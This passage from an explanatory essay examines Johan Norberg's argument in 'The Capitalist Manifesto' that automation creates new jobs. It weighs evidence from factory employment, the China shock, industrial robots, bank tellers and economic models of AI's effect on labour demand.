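# Johan Norberg on AI, automation and jobs in "The Capitalist Manifesto"

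## The book and its argument about machines and work

Johan Norberg is a Swedish author and documentary maker who defends free trade and free markets. He studied the history of ideas at Stockholm University, worked for the Swedish free-market think tank Timbro, and has been a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, since 2007. He became known abroad with *In Defence of Global Capitalism* (2001), a reply to the anti-globalisation movement. *The Capitalist Manifesto* returns to the subject two decades later and answers a wider set of opponents. On his page for the book, Norberg says that right-wing and left-wing populists and much of the establishment now share the story that capitalism created prosperity but that it ended up in far too few hands. According to Reason's *Johan Norberg* (2023), an interview by the American libertarian magazine, he was motivated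 by a growing belief on both sides that free enterprise and limited government are failing to raise living standards.

In a sympathetic *Book review* (2023) for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, Kristian Niemietz calls the book a "two-front war". Some chapters criticise the anti-capitalist left, others the anti-liberal right, chiefly in its American form, and a few apply to both. Other reviewers were less enthusiastic. In *Why do you love capitalism?*, published in the New Statesman, Michael Lind (2023) wrote that a nuanced defence of the Western economic order since the 1980s would be timely, but he did not think Norberg had written one. The economist Geoffrey Carliner (2024), in a review of *The Capitalist Manifesto*, liked the book but called it a polemic and noted that it contains no new research. Norberg's case about work therefore depends on other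 people's findings and the reasoning that connects them.

### How much of the book concerns AI

Judging by its plan and reviews, Norberg's *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023) says very little about AI. The English edition came out on 15 June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the Swedish original, *Det kapitalistiska manifestet* (2021), appeared on 26 October 2021, thirteen months before ChatGPT. The Spanish translation, *El manifiesto capitalista*, lists both 2021 and 2023 in its copyright line and includes poverty figures up to 2022, so Norberg updated the text after the Swedish edition.

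Norberg did not add a chapter on AI. The Spanish edition has nine chapters, on subjects including the richest 1 per cent, industrial policy, China and the climate. Chapter 5, "Monopoly or Minecraft?", is about the market power of technology companies. In *Ett nytt försvar av världskapitalismen*, a review of the Swedish edition for an economics journal, Jonas Grafström and Dante Ljung (2022) report Norberg's argument that MySpace and Yahoo once looked unbeatable too, and that nothing guarantees that Google or Amazon will stay dominant. Neither they nor Carliner mention AI. Automation comes up in chapter 3, whose title refers to the silence of the factory whistle. Citing the book on chatbots and office jobs therefore extends an argument that Norberg made about factories.

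### The argument in five steps

Chapter 3 responds to the belief, held by many on both left and right, that free trade caused the deindustrialisation of the West, meaning a fall in manufacturing's share of jobs. By Niemietz's account, Norberg replies that automation and rising productivity eliminated far more factory jobs than trade did, and he denies that the losses were a bad thing. He argues that the processes that make some jobs redundant also lower prices, which makes people richer and so creates demand for work in other sectors. Norberg grants that the new jobs are not always dream jobs, but finds no evidence that people like their work less than they did in earlier decades.

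Many other writers reason the same way. The essay *Don't Fear AI* argues that technology spurs productivity, which spurs spending, which creates other jobs. In full, the argument has five steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. **A machine raises labour productivity**, which is output per worker or per hour worked. The machine has to cost less than the labour it saves, or no firm will buy it.
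2. **Costs fall, and prices fall with them.** This needs competition. A firm without rivals can keep the saving.
3. **Buyers have money left over.** Most of them must still have their incomes, so the job losses cannot come everywhere at once.
4. **They spend the money on other things.** They must have wants that they could not afford to satisfy before.
5. **That spending creates other jobs.** Workers must be able to move to the new jobs, and the jobs must consist of something that people still do better than machines.

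Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 workers make 10,000 chairs a year, that each earns $30,000, and that wages are the only cost. The chairs cost $3 million to make and sell for $300 each. Then a machine lets 50 workers make the same 10,000 chairs. Wages drop to $1.5 million, the machine costs $500,000 a year, and competition pushes the price down to $200. Buyers now have $1 million that they used to spend on chairs. If they spend it in restaurants, and wages are the only cost there too, it pays for about 33 cooks and waiters. The $500,000 for the machine pays for about 17 people who build and service it. Together, these are about 50 new jobs, as many as were lost in chair making.

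The example balances because every dollar saved becomes somebody's wages, which may not happen in practice. If the chair maker has no competitors and keeps the price at $300, the owner gets the $1 million as profit, and the share of chair revenue going to wages falls from all of it to two-thirds. This lowers what economists call the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. The owner may still create jobs by spending the profit. If prices do fall but the restaurants have kitchens that run themselves, buyers spend their $1 million there and almost nobody gets hired.

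Hours of work can also fall without anyone suffering. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, a critic of the argument, states it fairly in *Racing the machine* (2017), reprinted by Social Europe. Once machines raise what workers produce in an hour, he writes, the workers can take the gain as more pay for the same hours or the same pay for fewer. People in rich countries have mostly taken the higher pay. According to a 2026 speech from Sweden's central bank, published in English by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), average hours have fallen only somewhat in a century, partly through longer holidays, and almost 80 per cent of employed Swedes still work full time.

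### Technological unemployment and the lump of labour

Norberg's argument rules out technological unemployment, lasting joblessness that arises when machines replace labour faster than new uses for it appear. John Maynard Keynes introduced the term in a 1930 essay, according to Bunge's 2026 speech for the Swedish central bank, *Hur kan AI påverka ekonomin och penningpolitiken*.

The worry is much older. The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) traces it to the early nineteenth-century British economist David Ricardo. His argument relied on circulating capital, roughly the funds employers use to pay wages. Money spent on a machine is no longer available to hire people, so workers as a class could lose even while the employer gains. Industrialisation continued and the prediction did not come true. But in 1989 Paul Samuelson, a leading twentieth-century economist, returned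 to it in a paper called "Ricardo Was Right" and argued that technology could do this kind of damage after all.

Optimists usually answer that such fears rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. If the amount were fixed, every job automated would leave one fewer for people. In the chair example, however, the money saved on chairs pays for work that nobody was doing before. Historical evidence also supports the optimists. Bunge points out that unemployment has shown no tendency to rise over time, even though inventors have designed many machines specifically to replace people. *Don't Fear AI* adds that American unemployment has tended to be lower in periods when productivity was higher. This evidence is weaker, since a booming economy can improve both figures regardless of automation.

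But the lump of labour fallacy is easy to over-apply. Even if the amount of work is not fixed, new work may not arrive soon enough for the people who lost the old work, and machines may do it instead of people. Someone can therefore accept that the lump of labour is a mistake and still fear technological unemployment, because the conditions attached to the five steps might fail.

### Where the argument can fail

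Competition is the condition Norberg states most explicitly. The Spectator's *A vigorous and persuasive defense of capitalism* quotes his preface, where he bases his case for capitalism on competitive pressure and not on the good character of business owners, who "often do not behave well unless they have to." On this view, a firm cuts its prices because a rival will take its customers if it doesn't. Norberg's optimism about machines should therefore weaken in any industry where a few firms are safe from rivals. His chapter on the technology companies tries in part to show that they are not safe.

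Norberg also accepts that workers can have trouble moving into new jobs, and Niemietz reports two obstacles from the book. Residents who block new building raise housing costs, which makes it harder to move to where the good jobs are. The spread of occupational licensing, under which people need official permission to practise a trade, shuts newcomers out. Norberg blames both on too little market freedom, so he doesn't see them as objections to capitalism, but they do count against any claim that new jobs follow automatically.

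In Norberg's own country, Sweden, new jobs did not replace old ones for a long time. According to Bergh and Wernberg (2025), in *AI kommer att ta våra jobb*, Sweden was the fourth richest country in the world in 1970, with unemployment of 2 per cent. Higher energy prices, inflation and weak job growth followed. Governments tried and failed to rescue industrial firms, while devaluations and a growing public sector kept open unemployment low until the crisis of the 1990s. The share of adults not working then rose to 23 per cent, and real wages stood still from 1975 to 1995. Bergh and Wernberg call this a job destruction trap. SOU's *Från it till AI* (2025), from the Swedish government's series of official reports, explains that rules protecting existing jobs do not stop automation from removing them, but do stop new kinds of work from developing.

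Norberg could accept all of that, since it points to the remedy he favours. The period is a poor test of what machines do, because it also included an energy shock and a banking and currency crisis. But it does show that a rich country can go twenty years without the new jobs and higher wages we would expect from the argument. Ekonomistas' *AI Can Make Society Richer* (2026), a post on a blog by Swedish economists, is optimistic about the technology but still argues that broad gains depend on policy: flexible labour markets, competition, good education, and safety nets that are robust but encourage work.

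New jobs may go to different people from those who lost the old ones. The speech on the BIS site gives the example of telephone operators, most of them young women. When automatic exchanges replaced them, those who lost their positions had to stop working or take jobs that paid less. Later, employment rose among young women of similar background, who went into offices, services and new occupations. An economist who looked only at the employment rate of young women would conclude that the argument was right, but would miss the operators' losses.

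The least certain condition is that there will be new work that people do better than machines. Skidelsky and the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind both question it. Both wrote before Norberg's book came out and, like most of the economists relevant to the subject, dispute the general argument without naming him. Skidelsky distinguishes displacing people, which sends them to other work, from replacing them, which leaves no other work to go to. If robots can replace people, he finds it hard to see where the process would settle "until the human race itself becomes redundant." In a talk at Oxford, Susskind (2020) recalled that the economist Wassily Leontief had said in the early 1980s that computers and robots would be to workers what cars and tractors had been to horses.

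The comparison is useful because most of the five steps held for horses too. Tractors raised productivity, food got cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things. None of that spending put horses back to work, because there was hardly anything left that a horse did better than an engine. People, unlike horses, can learn new trades, and for two centuries that has been enough to keep them in work. Whether it remains enough depends on how many things machines do well, which can't be determined from the economics of prices and spending.

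### What Norberg has said elsewhere

Outside the book, Norberg has talked about automation mainly in a series of very short videos. Norberg's *Dead Wrong with Johan Norberg* ran from 2015 to 2020 and reached 172 episodes, typically under two minutes long. Each opens with a popular belief that Norberg then rejects. His dated statements on machines before the book are these:

- **January 2017:** a *Dead Wrong* video on manufacturing.
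- **1 March 2017:** the date under which the Cato Institute (2017) lists his part in "Robots and I: how will automation shape the Gigabit Age?", an event of the Vodafone Institute for Society and Communications.
- **8 November 2017:** "Attack of the Cash Machines", an episode of Norberg's *Dead Wrong* (2017). The belief under attack is that cash machines wiped out bank tellers and that the same is now happening in every industry.
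- **31 January 2018:** "Drones", from Norberg's *Dead Wrong* (2018), against the idea that drones will put pilots out of work and that everybody else will soon follow.
- **14 November 2018:** "Killer Robots", also from Norberg's *Dead Wrong* (2018), against Elon Musk's warning that AI is "more dangerous than nukes". The producer's blog carries it as Norberg's *Will the Robots Kill Us?*
- **October 2019:** Norberg's *More Robots, More Problems?* (2019), against the fear that automation will lead to mass unemployment.

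The killer-robots video concerns safety and has no bearing on jobs. (Musk evidently took no lasting offence, since his praise for *The Capitalist Manifesto* now heads Norberg's page for it.)

The 2019 video comes closest to the present debate. Its announcement cites a report that 47 per cent of all jobs "will be automated by 2030" and objects that people misinterpret the report. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and his colleague Michael Osborne made the 47 per cent figure famous, and the objection is right about the wording. In a talk two months later, Frey (2019) described the figure as an estimate from 2012 that roughly 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation. A job at high risk may survive for decades, or its content may change while its name stays the same. Norberg still needs the five steps to explain what happens to people who do lose their jobs, because a correct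 reading of the figure does not settle that.

Norberg returned to the theme in 2026 in *Kreativ förstörelse måste få vara obekvämt* ("Creative destruction must be allowed to be uncomfortable"), an essay for Timbro's magazine Smedjan. He wrote it in response to an anthology of texts by Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, the winners of the 2025 economics prize. Creative destruction is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products and firms drive out old ones, and Norberg concludes from it that comfort leads to stagnation.

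## Factory workers and bank tellers: the historical cases

Norberg's main example of creative destruction is the factory. According to Carliner, he observes that manufacturing jobs have been declining since the 1970s in the United States, Germany and Japan, and since 2013 even in China. American industrial production, meanwhile, has more than doubled since 1980. Norberg uses these figures to argue that productivity eliminated more factory jobs than trade did.

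### Why factory jobs fell while output rose

Employment in an industry equals its output divided by output per worker, so if output doubles and output per worker triples, employment falls by a third. The American case is similar. In a favourable review, Woronoff (2024) gives the book's figures as a loss of about a third of manufacturing jobs over 45 years, while output more than doubled. The same calculation works for 2001 to 2024. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, real value added in American manufacturing rose by 50 per cent over that period, and value added per hour by 93 per cent. Dividing 1.50 by 1.93 gives 0.78, and employment did fall by 22 per cent, or 3.6 million workers.

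But the division is correct whatever caused the change. If output had tripled along with output per worker, no jobs would have been lost, so we also have to ask why factories didn't sell three times as much. One reason is that people spend a larger share of their money on services as they get richer. *Disappearing act*, an article on deindustrialisation, puts goods at around 60 per cent of American consumption in 1950 and a third today. Another is that Americans bought foreign goods instead. Imports can even raise measured productivity by forcing the least efficient plants to close, which raises the average.

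By Woronoff's account, Norberg attributes almost seven times as many of the job losses to productivity, chiefly through automation, as to outsourcing. The ratio matches a study cited in *Disappearing act*, in which Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University attribute 88 per cent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to productivity and 13 per cent to trade. Any such split treats productivity and trade as separate causes, but they overlap.

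The longer history gives Norberg more support. A World Economic Forum (2017) article puts manufacturing at 38 per cent of American non-farm employment in 1943 and describes a large decline in the share ever since, beginning decades before China exported much. Trade with China is an even less plausible explanation for China's own losses. In an episode of Chicago Booth's podcast *Capitalisn't*, the economist Dani Rodrik said that China had lost 30 million manufacturing jobs in 15 years, more than exist in the United States and Germany combined, while its production and exports kept growing. Rodrik added that he had not come easily to the conclusion that manufacturing can no longer be relied on for jobs.

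The falling share obscures a sudden drop in the number of jobs. The United States had more than 17 million factory workers in 2000, but about a third fewer ten years later. A slow rise in productivity since the 1940s doesn't explain why so many jobs disappeared in one decade, and China joined the World Trade Organization during that decade.

### The China shock

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did the best-known research on the subject. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They compared zones whose industries competed directly with Chinese goods (a furniture town, say) with zones whose industries did not. Imports can also rise because American demand is changing, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing capacity.

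According to a summary on interest.co.nz, their 2013 paper links Chinese competition to a net loss of 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. In later work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they put the losses at up to 2.4 million jobs through 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing. A second AEI paper questions whether the shock was big enough to explain a populist revolt. It estimates that, compared with a less exposed zone, about one in 22 manufacturing workers in a more exposed zone lost a manufacturing job, or four to five of every 1,000 people of working age.

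Norberg answered the 2.4 million figure in a *Dead Wrong* video, "Did China Take Our Jobs?", by pointing to the cycle of job loss and job creation. He has a good case on the national scale, since 2.4 million jobs over 12 years is 200,000 a year, and Woronoff reports that the American economy adds around 2 to 3 million a year on average. In his book, Norberg goes further and cites a study in which trade with China increased the number of American jobs.

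AEI's *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock* describes one such result, by Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu. In their preferred estimate, Chinese imports eliminated 533,000 jobs between 1999 and 2011, the years in dispute, while American exports created 411,000, for a net loss of 122,000. When they start the count in 1991, they get a net gain of 379,000 jobs.

None of this addresses what Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured. Archbridge Institute's *The Real Story of the China Shock* fairly complains that politicians quote their papers as if they had counted jobs for the whole country, when they compared local labour markets. The same article accepts their findings that, in the affected areas, manufacturing employment fell steeply, unemployment rose, and displaced workers mostly stayed where they were. An export job in Seattle does little for a furniture maker in North Carolina who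 doesn't move. Autor is not a protectionist, and in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Did China Eat America’s Jobs?* he calls opening up trade with China "a very good thing".

Much depends, then, on why people stayed. Part of the answer may be the two barriers Norberg names, costly housing and occupational licensing. In an interview with Nick Gillespie, *Capitalism Made Us All Richer. So Why Are We Unhappy?*, Norberg also conceded that "we are pretty bad at retraining" and at getting the mobility an economy needs. He was talking about men who have left the workforce, a trend he traces to the years after the Second World War.

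But cheaper housing and fewer licences would not have solved everything. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could take factory jobs without first learning a new speciality. The growing parts of today's economy need much less physical strength, so a former steelworker who could afford to move to Boston would still have to find suitable work there.

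### Industrial robots

Norberg's defence of trade is weaker if trade caused the factory job losses of the 2000s, but his defence of machines is unaffected. The conservative writer Oren Cass makes roughly this distinction. According to Econlib, a free-market economics site, he argues that a factory that automates stays open and may even hire, whereas one that loses to imports probably closes. Econlib replies that productivity growth was still the main cause of the losses over 30 years, as output nearly doubled while employment fell from 17.5 million to 12.4 million.

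In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested how automation affects local areas, using the same commuting zones and roughly the same years, 1990 to 2007. They calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of industrial robots firms in each industry had installed per thousand workers, so a zone full of car plants scored high. To avoid mistaking a local slump for an effect of robots, they relied on the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, which local conditions in America could hardly have caused.

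They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In a population of 100,000 with 60,000 workers, that means 60 more robots and about 200 fewer jobs, or a little over three jobs lost per robot. These national estimates allow for the benefit that other areas get from cheaper goods. The relative losses in the exposed zones were larger.

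The robot research is awkward for Norberg in a way that the China research isn't. He can fairly answer that robots were still few, that the total effect was small, and that a study ending in 2007 leaves out later recovery. But the five-step argument says that savings from a machine come back as demand for other work, and in this case, over 17 years, too little came back to make up for the jobs lost. Blaming machines instead of Chinese imports therefore doesn't make the losses harmless. Still, the methods in both the robot and the China research are better at comparing places than at estimating a national total, which always requires further assumptions.

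### Whether the new jobs are worse

Norberg also argues that the lost jobs were not as good as people remember. He told Gillespie that the workers called the factories dirty and dangerous and said they worked there so that their sons would not have to. Turnover was high and jobs were insecure. The only group he could find with secure, decently paid union jobs was in Detroit in 1953, and he says they earned, adjusted for inflation, what an Amazon warehouse now pays a beginner.

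Laurence Siegel, who likes the book, checked this in *Johan Norberg's Plan to Save the World Through Capitalism* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024). He puts average union pay in Detroit factories in 1953 at $1.30 an hour, or $15.21 in today's money, which supports Norberg. But he calls it a "weird misstatement" to say that the whole memory of good factory work rests on one city in one year. Siegel grew up in Cleveland, near two big plants, and many of his neighbours held factory jobs for years and owned modest homes. His evidence is anecdotal, but Norberg's claim is so sweeping that even anecdotal evidence weakens it.

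Econlib's *They Didn't Take Our Jobs* calculates that services account for 90 per cent of the jobs created since 1979, and that most of the new service jobs are in sectors that pay better than manufacturing. This supports Norberg's view that work in general has not become less satisfying, but the people who lost factory jobs did not necessarily get the better ones. If a town loses a mill and gains a hospital, the nurses will be content with their work, but few of them will have come from the mill.

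Work has also become much safer. Lind quotes Norberg's figures for the United States, where about 20 to 25 of every 100,000 workers died on the job in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with around 3.4 now. Lind finds it odd to credit free markets with this. The number comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that has policed workplace safety since the Nixon administration set it up in 1971, and Lind thinks the agency surely contributed to the improvement.

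Lind is probably right, though he doesn't estimate how much of the credit belongs to safety law. The average would have fallen somewhat without any inspectors because people moved from mines and mills into offices, and rising productivity does deserve credit for that part. Neither Lind nor Norberg separates the two effects. Lind's objection does show that a safer workplace is not evidence for markets alone, since the United States had both markets and safety law during most of the improvement.

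### Cash machines and bank tellers

Norberg has to argue that other industries made up for the lost factory jobs. The cash machine seems to be a stronger example, in which bank tellers kept their jobs. He used it in his 2017 video "Attack of the Cash Machines". The standard account is the economist James Bessen's (2015) article *Toil and Technology*, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

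American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and installed them faster from the mid-1990s, eventually reaching more than 400,000. The machines took over the teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time on work a machine couldn't do, such as getting to know small business owners and selling them financial services.

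In Bessen's figures, the number of tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13, or to 0.65 of the old number, while the number of branches grew by 43 per cent. Since 0.65 × 1.43 is 0.93, there would have been 93 urban tellers in 2004 for every 100 in 1988. Without the new branches there would have been 65, so the expansion made up for about four-fifths of the loss. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 per cent to make up for all of it. Bessen's claim that teller jobs "did not disappear" stands, but these two figures don't show growth in those jobs.

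Other accounts report a doubling in teller jobs. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, says they rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. The writer Calum Chace objects in *The ATM automation meme* that a third fewer tellers per branch and 40 per cent more branches can't produce a doubling. The likely explanation is that the doubling covers 40 years and Bessen's figures only 16, so most of the growth must have happened outside Bessen's period, much of it while cash machines were still rare. The historical counts are also somewhat uncertain. An older book, *Moths to the Flame*, says American banks shed almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, over a third of the total, which doesn't fit with steady growth.

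Chace's more serious objection is that deregulation, not the cash machine, produced the new branches. American law had long limited where banks could open branches, and the states and Congress lifted most of those limits in the 1980s and 1990s. Both explanations can be partly true, since a bank needs permission to open a branch and a reason to expect a profit from it. Norberg would hardly mind giving deregulation some of the credit. But the more credit it deserves, the less we can learn about automation from the tellers, because the machines would then have removed a third of the jobs at each branch and a coincidental change in the law would have replaced them.

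Then the number of tellers fell. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 350,000 in 2023, about 40 per cent fewer than in 2010. In EconoFact's *Winners and Losers from Technological Change* (2024), a speaker who tells the same story as Bessen says, citing the figure from memory, that the government expects a further drop of 20 or 25 per cent in ten years. The decline had already begun when Norberg made his video.

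The later figures don't refute Bessen, who was describing the years up to 2004. But his mechanism only works while customers still come to the branch. Cash machines replaced part of the teller's work, which made branches cheaper to run and the rest of the teller's work more valuable. If customers bank by phone instead of visiting, a bank has no reason to open more branches, however cheap they are.

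Something similar happened to travel agents earlier. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counts more than 210,000 travel agent jobs lost to booking websites, and presents bank tellers as the better outcome. Tellers now look more like travel agents than they did when Brookings made the comparison. Norberg's general argument still holds, since he never promised that any one occupation would last. But the example is now a much weaker reply to people who predicted that machines would replace bank tellers, because they were too early but may turn out to have been largely right.

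### Seventy years of flat wages

Bessen's older example, nineteenth-century weaving, holds up better. Power looms eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Each yard now took a fiftieth of the labour, so employment could grow only if people bought more than fifty times as much cloth. They did, because cloth had become so cheap. Weavers' wages also rose sharply late in the century, though Bessen notes that factory wages had been stagnant for decades before that. He thinks they rose once technical skills and training became standardised, so that a worker's experience was worth something to other employers.

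Carl Benedikt Frey bases his objection on those decades. In his 2019 lecture at the Oxford Martin School, he accepts the long-run gain. Incomes in Britain are roughly 40 times higher than at the start of the Industrial Revolution, after inflation, and he attributes much of the increase to machines. But he disputes that workers shared in it from the beginning. For about seven decades the British economy grew while ordinary people's wages hardly moved. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Frey thinks Engels described his own time fairly accurately, though he was wrong about the future.

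Frey admits the wage data are poor, so he looks for other signs. People born in 1850 were shorter than people born in 1750, which suggests they had eaten worse as children. Artisans who had made whole products at home lost income to factories. Manufacturers designed early spinning machines specifically for children to tend, because children cost little and could not bargain. Workers petitioned Parliament to block the machines, and some workers, the Luddites, smashed them. The government sent a larger army against the Luddites than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon in Spain and Portugal.

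Machines may not have been the only cause of the pause. Britain was at war with France for much of the period and its population was growing fast, both of which would have held down living standards anyway. But Frey's argument doesn't depend on machines being the only cause. He argues that a country can follow the path Norberg describes, and reach the outcome Norberg predicts, while most of the people who live through the change never benefit.

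Norberg acknowledges that there are losers. In a lecture and discussion in Warsaw in September 2025, published as *Why will the free market save the world?* (Norberg and Balcerowicz, 2025), he granted that many Estonians lost their jobs in the market reforms of the 1990s, which he believes saved the country. Discussing trade agreements rather than machines, he also urged politicians to talk about the long term and not just "the trivial short-term costs". But Engels' pause lasted long enough that a cotton mill worker could have spent an entire working life in it, from age ten to sixty.

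## AI and office work: whether the pattern holds

The announcement of Norberg's 2019 video was right that people misread the figure of 47 per cent of jobs "automated by 2030". How Frey and Osborne calculated the 47 per cent in 2013 shows why.

### The 47 per cent forecast

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of 702 American occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those 70, using official descriptions of how much each job depends on things they considered hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne classed those above 70 per cent as high risk, and 47 per cent of American workers had jobs in them.

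The probability is an estimate of whether computers could do the job. It leaves out whether a machine would be cheaper than a person, whether customers and regulators would accept it, and how many new jobs might appear in the meantime. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and their time frame was a loose "decade or two". Other people added the 2030 deadline and the word "will".

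Some critics of the figure misread it in the same way. *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn’t happen* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, treats it as a forecast of job losses and compares it with what followed. The American economy added 16 million jobs after 2013. The number of insurance underwriters, the occupation ITIF lists as most at risk, grew by 16.4 per cent up to the end of 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, listed as the safest, fell by 8.9 per cent. Across all occupations, the correlation between risk and job loss was a modest 0.26.

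This test counts less against an estimate of what computers could do than it would against a forecast, and it ends a year before ChatGPT's release. But it shows that technical exposure poorly predicted which occupations would shrink over eight years. That matters for the newer research on AI and jobs because most of it also ranks occupations by exposure.

In a study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn identified a more basic problem, which is that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, yet only about a quarter of those clerks worked with no teamwork or face-to-face contact. When Arntz and her colleagues used survey data on individual workers' tasks, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 per cent. LSE Blogs' *Are the robots about to take all the jobs* calls the study important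 and "predictably underreported".

Frey and Osborne's list of obstacles to automation is also dated. It includes originality and persuasion, but generative AI now writes, draws and argues. Correcting a misreading of their 2013 paper therefore does little to show how much office work machines can do today.

Norberg has made no known statement on generative AI and jobs since 2023, in English or Swedish. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within five years, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026). In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. The Inquirer column notes that most economists are sceptical of mass joblessness.

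### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo, who did the research on industrial robots, also built a model that helps to locate the disagreement. They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which goes either to people or to machines. Automation then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

- **Displacement effect:** demand for labour falls when machines take over tasks that people did.
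- **Productivity effect:** cheaper production means that the economy makes and buys more, which raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do.
- **Reinstatement effect:** demand for labour rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, measured by value. Total wages are then 60, and the owners of the machines get the other 40. Now automation cuts people's share of the tasks to 50 per cent.

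| Situation | People's share of tasks | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Automation, no extra output | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Automation, output up 5% | 50% | 105 | 52.5 |
| Automation, output up 20% | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| Automation and new tasks, output up 9% | 55% | 109 | 60 |

Without new tasks, people's share of output falls from 60 to 50 per cent, so output has to rise by 20 per cent to keep total wages where they were. If new tasks bring the share back up to 55 per cent, growth of about 9 per cent is enough. At a share of 30 per cent output would have to double, and at 10 per cent it would have to grow sixfold.

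Most of the steps in Norberg's argument, from the cheaper product to the extra spending, describe the productivity effect. Few economists deny that this effect exists, but lower prices don't guarantee that it will be as large as the displacement effect. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces will displace the worker while adding little to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". One example would be an automated phone menu that saves a company some wages but saves its customers nothing. Norberg's argument therefore depends on either large productivity gains or a steady supply of new tasks for people, and how much of each will arrive is an open empirical question.

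In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the four decades after the Second World War, new tasks roughly made up for the ones Americans lost to machines. Over the following three decades, machines took over tasks faster, the creation of new tasks slowed, and productivity grew more slowly. Their estimates rely on changes in the labour share within industries, which can also shift for other reasons, such as weaker unions or less competition. Still, the slowdown began well before generative AI, so it would be rash to assume that the post-war balance is normal.

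### Expertise and the limits of new work

Total wages of 60 could mean 60 people earning 1 each or 40 people earning 1.5. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor, the economist known for the China research, and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that automation's effect on employment and pay in an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the easy ones, the remaining work demands more skill and fewer people qualify, so pay rises while employment falls. If it removes the difficult ones, more people can do the remaining work, so employment can grow while pay falls.

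Their data on American occupations over four decades fit this pattern. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, and those who remained earned more. Inventory clerks lost some of the more skilled parts of their job, and their numbers rose as their wages fell.

This complicates Norberg's argument more than it refutes it, since jobs may well remain plentiful. But an occupation can lose what made it worth training for even if the number of jobs does not fall. If AI can draft a competent contract, many more people may be able to handle routine legal work. That would be good for clients and the newcomers, but bad for lawyers who spent years learning to draft. Autor (2024) sees an opportunity in the same change, arguing in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*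 that AI could extend expertise to a larger set of workers.

Daniel Susskind goes further and doubts that the new tasks will go to people. He uses the term "lump of labour fallacy fallacy" for the optimists' assumption that people will do whatever additional work appears. If machines are the better choice for the new tasks too, people's share in the table stays at 50 per cent or continues to fall, however many new tasks appear.

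An optimist can answer that people have always found it hard to picture the work that will replace old jobs. Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026) reports that the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, a job that later disappeared. Blacksmiths, once found in almost every village, were too few by 1900 to have their own census category. Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller used successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to find when each title first appeared. They estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

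The finding is the best evidence that reinstatement happens on a large scale, but it has limits. A new title sometimes describes an old job that has become more specialised, and the count covers nearly eighty years, long enough to include several painful decades. Before 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, but afterwards it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, in low-paid services. Many of those professions are now among the most exposed to AI.

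Optimists have another argument, comparative advantage, that doesn't rely on history. Even if machines become better than people at everything, computing power costs money, so it makes sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is a good reason to expect that some work for people will remain, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, and most were still replaced. If machines keep getting cheaper, pay for the remaining human work can fall too, and Susskind's objection then becomes one about wages.

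### Total employment and the hiring of the young

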